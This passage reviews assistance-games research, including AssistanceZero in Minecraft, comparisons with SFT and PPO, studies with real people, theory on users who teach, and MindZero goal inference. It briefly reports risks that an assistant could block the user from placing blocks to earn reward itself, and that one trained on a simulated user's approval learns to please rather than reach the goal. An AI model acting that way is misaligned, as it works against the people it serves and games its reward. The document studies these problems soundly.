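An assistant that works well with one simulated user may not help real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models. They recorded five people building houses in 18 games, nine alone and nine with help from an experienced Minecraft player who couldn't see the goal.

Two of the models learned to maximize the reward without any human data. Three imitated the recordings. The other three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search. The imitator's probabilities guide the search, which then shifts toward actions with higher reward. The table shows the versions trained on all 18 games, along with the two models trained without human data.

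| User | Prediction error on people's actions | House completed after 5 minutes (%) | After 10 minutes (%) | After 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 44 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | 42 | 80 | 95 |

The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actions people took when playing alone. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%, and 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000. The reward-driven models built far too quickly and predicted people badly. The imitator predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because of compounding error. Adding planning made predictions slightly less accurate but brought building speed close to that of real people.

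Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight user models and tested it with all of them. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-driven models did worst. As in Suh and colleagues' chat experiments, the training carried over only if the simulated user behaved like a person, and making that user more skilled did not make up for unrealistic behavior.

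Even the best of these models plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it doesn't choose actions to teach the assistant. It may still have learned some cooperative habits from the nine recordings with a helper.

### SFT and the study with 16 people

To compare assistance games with imitation learning, Laidlaw and colleagues copied the usual stages of language-model training. In place of pretraining, they recorded the imitation-based user building 10,000 houses, removed the goal from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the user's next action. Used as an assistant, this network works like autocomplete, acting mostly when it can predict the user's next action with high confidence. Empower's training also encourages this caution.

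They then applied SFT to the pretrained network, using the nine games in which the experienced player had been the assistant. They tried 540 combinations of settings and kept the best. The test used the user model that combines imitation and planning, which the AssistanceZero assistant had also trained with.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | User's block actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
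| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| SFT | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

AssistanceZero reduced the user's work by 27%, and SFT by less than 2%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each person built the same house five times: once for practice, and then alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which assistant they had. The human expert couldn't see the house either, and the researchers note that none of the assistants had encountered the houses before.

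| Assistant | Average helpfulness (1–5) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls one block too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Participants described the SFT assistant as no help at all.

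This is good evidence that AssistanceZero helps real people and that this SFT assistant doesn't. Unlike many chat studies, the comparison included tests with people, not only with the simulator used to train the assistant.

### What differed between the assistants

In the two simulated tests, PPO and AssistanceZero both trained an assistant to solve the assistance game, so the gap between them mainly reflects the algorithm. SFT trained an assistant to copy an expert, so its gap to AssistanceZero reflects differences in objective, data and algorithm.

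| | PPO | SFT | AssistanceZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from | Rewards | Recorded actions | Rewards, real houses, user's actions and its own search |
| Practice games | 4.9 million steps | None of its own | 8.2 million steps, with search |
| Simulated user in the test | Imitation | Imitation and planning | Both, with separately trained assistants |
| Tested with people | No | Yes | Yes |

Even the comparison with PPO is imperfect, because the PPO version that built 7.2% was rewarded only for its own actions and so wasn't playing exactly the same game. The versions with the original reward built at most 2.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the changed reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the user from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

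AssistanceZero also used far more computation than PPO, which could explain some of its lead. It took about 1.7 times as many practice steps and ran 100 simulations before each one, or roughly 820 million during training, while PPO needed only one decision from its network per step. A PPO run with equal computation would have been a useful check, especially since tuning made such a difference to PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming tests.

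Another untested option is to start PPO from the SFT assistant, as is usual for language models. The PPO settings that Laidlaw and colleagues list don't include a pretrained starting point. An assistant that already places some correct blocks might not learn to leave blocks alone.

The reported tests of SFT and PPO used different simulated users, so their results of 2.9% and 7.2% don't show which is better. The user in the SFT test completed 90.0% of the house alone, while the user in the PPO test completed only 70.8%, so the PPO assistant had more work left to do. The human study also didn't include PPO.

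SFT's main disadvantage was probably that it had only nine games of data, which is very little for a task with so many houses. Searching over settings can't make up for missing examples. The demonstrations were suitable because the expert had the same information as the assistant, so they didn't teach it to act on knowledge it lacked. The pretraining data did have that flaw, since the simulated builder could see the house. Participants rated the human expert above AssistanceZero, so a good enough copy of such an expert might well have won the comparison.

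AssistanceZero's training also suggests that imitation can work here. Its policy output learns to copy the search in situations that the assistant itself has reached, much as DAgger's learner copies an expert. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search, the policy output alone performed as well as the full system. But the search could supply millions of examples, which a human expert could not.

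The comparison also doesn't include RLHF, although Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to it. They argue that people would find it hard to judge single actions in this game, because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements and it is unclear whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. That is a good reason not to collect preferences between single actions, but people could compare longer stretches of play or whole games, as multi-turn preference methods do with conversations.

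### New theory on users who teach

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study what an assistant loses by assuming that the user acts as if working alone. In their example, a user and an assistant are building one of two shapes from blocks. The only useful next step for shape A is to place a block at the side, while for shape B it is equally good to place one at the side or on top.

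Suppose the assistant gives shape A a probability of 0.25, and the user places a block at the side. A user who wants B and acts as if alone would do this half the time, so the probability of A becomes

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The assistant still considers B more likely and builds it. A user who wants A has no better move, and making the simulated user more rational doesn't change the result.

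Now suppose the user thinks about what the assistant will infer. A user who wants B can place the block on top, which rules out A. If the assistant expects this, it can infer that a user who places the block at the side must want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning lets the assistant identify the goal after one action and gives an optimal pair of policies. Computing these policies takes a single round in which each player responds to the other, without a long search.

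The benefit depends on whether users actually teach. With the same starting probabilities, the assistant builds the right shape this often:

| Assistant assumes that the user | User acts as if alone | User teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 75% | 75% |
| Teaches | 62.5% | 100% |

An assistant that assumes its user is teaching it does worse when the user isn't, because it interprets a block carelessly placed at the side as a message. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such an assistant is at least easier to steer, because a user who wants A can always get it, while an assistant that doesn't assume teaching builds B for everyone. They tested the method in a simple simulated building task, so it is still unclear how often real people would teach this way.

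*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a user and an assistant can learn to cooperate over many rounds. In each round, the user has a goal and takes one action, the assistant responds with one action, and both receive the same reward. The goal can change between rounds.

Even small games have too many pairs of policies to try them all. With 10 goals and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

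The assistant's part of this result is model-free. It sees only the user's action, its own action and the reward, and it can use many standard learning algorithms. Assistance games therefore don't inherently require the assistant to plan with a model of the user. But the guarantee holds only if the user follows a prescribed algorithm and the game is small enough for the assistant to learn a separate response to each user action. A house-building game with 20,000 actions and hundreds of steps is far too large.

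The 63% limit applies to two players who have to learn a code together, but not to an assistant learning to help a user with fixed habits. In a one-exchange game with such a user, the assistant only has to find the response with the highest average reward for each action the user might take.

### Versions with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how developers could train a chat assistant in an assistance game. The actions would be messages, and the goals would be written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play the user, and another would judge the finished conversation against the description. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. Fooling the user would not raise the reward, which would come from the tests rather than the user's approval. This protection depends on how well the judge or the tests measure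 whether the goal was met.

Existing chat experiments come close to this plan. Suh and colleagues hid the goal from the assistant in the same way and succeeded with GRPO and a realistic simulator. Their result shows that a model-free algorithm can make progress in this kind of game if it starts with a language model that already writes sensible replies, a starting point that PPO in Minecraft lacked. Naous and colleagues used a similar setup, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing each user's intent, but when the simulated user's own ratings serve as the reward, the assistant again learns to please the user instead of reaching the goal.

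In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate prediction from action, as AssistanceZero does, but use GRPO for the prediction. A language model watches a person and lists several possible goals with a probability *q* for each. A planner then chooses how to help. The reward for the list is

Σ q · log(P(actions | goal) · P(goal)) − Σ q · log q

The first sum favors goals that are plausible and explain what the person did, and the second discourages premature certainty. In the duplicates example, the user opened two records that differed only in spelling. The reward for different beliefs is:

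| Belief in exact / near-duplicates | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 (no change) | −1.66 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | −1.52 |
| 0.23 / 0.77 (Bayes' rule) | −1.35 |
| 0 / 1 | −1.61 |

The model gets the highest reward when its belief matches the one given by Bayes' rule, so it can learn to infer goals without labels for the true goals. Training needs only an estimate of how likely each action would be under each goal, which a planner or another language model provides.

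Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simple grid world and in simulated homes, where the assistant helps with chores such as setting the table. Twelve people also did household tasks with the assistant. The results table shows the speedup in percent. The small model has 4 billion parameters, and the grid world used a version of it that can read images.

| Model that infers the goal | Grid world | Simulated household | Household with real people |
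|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| The same, after MindZero training | 23.0 | 19.1 | 19.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, untrained | 0.0 | 17.7 | 23.4 |

In the study with people, the difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant. Gemini gave no help in the grid world because its guess about the goal kept changing, so the assistant kept changing direction. The trained model also helped more when it considered several possible goals. When Zhang and colleagues had it name only the most likely one, the speedup in the simulated household fell from 19.1% to 10.3%, and without the term that discourages premature certainty it fell to 5.2%.

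These results show that model-free reinforcement learning can teach a model to infer hidden goals when the reward scores the inference directly. They also fit Laidlaw and colleagues' view that PPO failed because it had to learn both to predict and to act from one noisy reward. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train an assistant to predict and act together, or one with SFT on expert help, so their experiments can't show how much separating prediction from action contributed.
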